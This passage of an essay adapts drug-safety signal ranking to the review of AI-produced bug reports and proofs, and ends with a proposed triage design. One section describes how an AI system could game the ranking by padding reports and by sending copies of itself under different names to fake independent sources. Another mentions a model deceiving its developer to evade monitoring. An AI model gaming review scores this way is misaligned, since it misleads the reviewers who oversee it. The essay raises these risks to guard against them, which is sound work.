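The score also reproduces the reviewers' biases. If mathematicians have tended to reject proofs in an unfamiliar style, similar proofs will rank near the bottom. Nobody will then read them, so no new verdict can correct the mistake. vigiRank has the same weakness in principle, because it was trained on pairs that EMA had chosen to investigate.

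Using an AI judge's assessment as one of the features could make this worse. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes. Judges also underrate more accurate models, because they reject right answers to questions they would get wrong. An AI judge could therefore give low ranks to findings beyond its own ability, which may be the ones experts most want to see.

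### How a system could game the ranking

A detailed report takes a doctor some effort, but an AI system can write a detailed account of anything at almost no cost.

The vigiRank method gives higher scores to reports that are complete, include written narratives and come from many countries. An AI system could supply full details and a fluent narrative with every finding, and copies of the system submitting findings under different names could imitate the wide spread of sources.

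If developers train a system on which of its findings reviewers accepted, it may learn to produce whatever gets a finding to the top of the list, even if nobody intends this. No one seems to have measured this effect in a real review queue, but the First Proof referees saw one of the symptoms in proofs that covered routine details at length but the hardest step only briefly.

The best protection is to rely on features that are hard to fake, such as a test that reproduces a flaw or a proof of a trusted statement that Lean accepts. Keeping the weights secret may help for a while, but a system that receives enough verdicts could still work them out. Reviewers should also expect the score to become less reliable and keep checking it.

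### Serious-event lists and other routes

EU and California law already list serious AI incidents. The EU's AI Act covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues give the reporting deadlines as 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for the rest. California's list also includes some events that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

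A list of AI-produced claims that experts review whatever their score might include flaws that let an attacker into a system without a password, or weaknesses in a widely used cipher. But such a list selects claims for their severity, and in drug safety a death was a much poorer guide to real risks than an event that medicines often cause. The list for AI findings will probably produce many false alarms too, unless claims also need some evidence to qualify.

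Lists of serious harm can also miss early warnings. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that every serious incident may have milder predecessors. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for recording AI near misses.

Drug-safety reviewers also consider problems that were not flagged, and this practice carries over easily. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. EMA found nearly a third of its potential signals in 2025 outside its database. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that an organisation relying only on its own flags would miss a lot. A mathematician who recognises a supposedly new theorem as an old one, or a user whose program crashes, needs a way to get a finding reviewed even if it has a low score.

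### Learning from later outcomes

Later events can reveal what a system missed. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. They searched for each device in the FDA's device reports and in safety notices that manufacturers had published through regulators in 18 European countries.

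| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Matching report or notice | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| No match in either source | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices with a report or notice were ten times as likely to be recalled, but half of the recalled devices had neither. Some of the notices may have been part of the recall itself, so the two sources may have given even less early warning than these figures show.

AI-produced findings also have later outcomes, such as developers patching a flaw, attackers using it, or someone finding a counterexample to a theorem. These outcomes can take a long time to appear. The median time from approval to recall was 458 days, and an AI system may have been replaced several times by then. The record of outcomes is also incomplete, because people rarely follow up a finding that everyone ignored.

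### Harm and importance

In practice, drug-safety agencies look for harm. EMA's lists contain serious illnesses, and reviewers ask whether a patient needs protecting. The formal definition of a signal is wider. The CIOMS version, which Hammad and colleagues quote, covers events that are "either adverse or beneficial".

Experts who review AI-produced mathematics want to know whether a result is new and whether it changes how they think about a problem. The PRR and the IC measure neither. Disproportionality measures like these favour things that recur, so they may miss a new idea that appears only once.

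A ranking could be trained on past verdicts to score importance, but its scores would reflect what experts used to find important. The offhand remark that turned out to answer one of Erdős's questions would probably have scored badly. It seems better to score how likely a finding is to be correct and new, and let people judge its importance.

### The case for and against transfer

Drug safety is worth borrowing from mainly because its agencies have faced the same shortage of experts for decades and have measured their results. For example, vigiRank more than halved the number of initial assessments UMC's staff needed to find a signal, using features that take no expertise to count.

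AI-produced findings also have some advantages over drug reports. Balendran and colleagues suggest replacing rechallenge (giving a patient the suspect drug again) with reproducibility tests, and removing parts of an AI system one at a time to find the one responsible for an error. Doctors can seldom risk rechallenge, but engineers can rerun a failed task a hundred times, as long as the same version of the system is still available. Reviewers can also settle many AI findings far sooner than regulators can settle a suspected side effect.

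The argument against carrying over drug-safety statistics is that they depend on independent reports. If five doctors in five countries suspect the same drug, their reports together are evidence, even if each one is weak. A theorem has no comparable independent reports, and agreement among five copies of a model is close to a single report. Most doctors also have no incentive to get their reports to the top of a list, whereas an AI system may be trained to do this.

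Disproportionality doesn't work for single findings, because it gives the same value to true and false theorems. This objection is much weaker against the rest of the process, because merging duplicates, ranking by past verdicts, reviewing serious claims regardless of score and counting misses don't require a finding to recur. Each of these steps still needs changes to cope with copied errors and gaming.

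### A design that could work

Suppose a group of software maintainers receives 5,000 AI-produced bug reports a month from a dozen systems, and its reviewers have time for 400. The following design combines the parts of the drug-safety model that seem most likely to transfer. The numbers are invented, and nobody has tested the whole combination.

Each report names the AI system and its version, the kind of flaw, and the number of attempts behind it, if the sender knows. It also includes a test that should make the program fail, which runs automatically. If the program doesn't fail, the report goes back to the sender, unless the claim is on the serious list. Software then groups reports that seem to have the same cause and counts each group once.

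**Choosing what to review.** The maintainers divide the month's 400 reviews in advance:

| Reviews | How reports are chosen |
|---|---|
| 240 | Highest scores from a model trained on past verdicts |
| 80 | Claims on the serious list, whatever their score |
| 40 | Referrals from users, developers and other projects |
| 40 | Random choice from everything left, including returned reports |

**Reviewers.** People decide whether the flaw is real, whether it is new, and how much it matters, and record each answer separately. They see the features behind a score because these can be meaningful even when the score itself is opaque, as Caster and colleagues note. Two people judge some reports independently, without seeing the score, to show how far the verdicts can be trusted. If AI judges help with the review, the maintainers first test them on about 100 reports with known answers, the number Hossain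 and colleagues used to choose a voting method. Their test selected a plain majority vote on all eight datasets, so an elaborate method may not be needed.

Once a month, a program calculates how often each AI system makes each kind of error per attempt, or per report if the number of attempts is unknown. It flags a system if its rate for an error exceeds a fixed limit or is much higher than other systems' rates. The fixed limit catches errors common to every system. When a system is flagged, reviewers check its reports for that error, but a flag does not automatically reject any report.

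To estimate how many real flaws the process misses, the maintainers mix in 50 reports of flaws they have already confirmed privately. If 35 reach the reviewers, the process finds about 70% of such flaws, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 81%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because confirmed flaws tend to be the kind that people already know how to recognise. The random reviews cover less familiar kinds, and if attackers later use a flaw, the maintainers check whether any of the unread reports described it.

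The maintainers should write all this down before they start. For medical AI, *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends fixing in advance the baseline, alert thresholds, review frequency, responsible people and grounds for withdrawal. Here the maintainers would also specify when to retrain the score, such as after any major new version of a system. If randomly chosen reports prove real as often as the highest-scoring ones, the maintainers should stop using the score.
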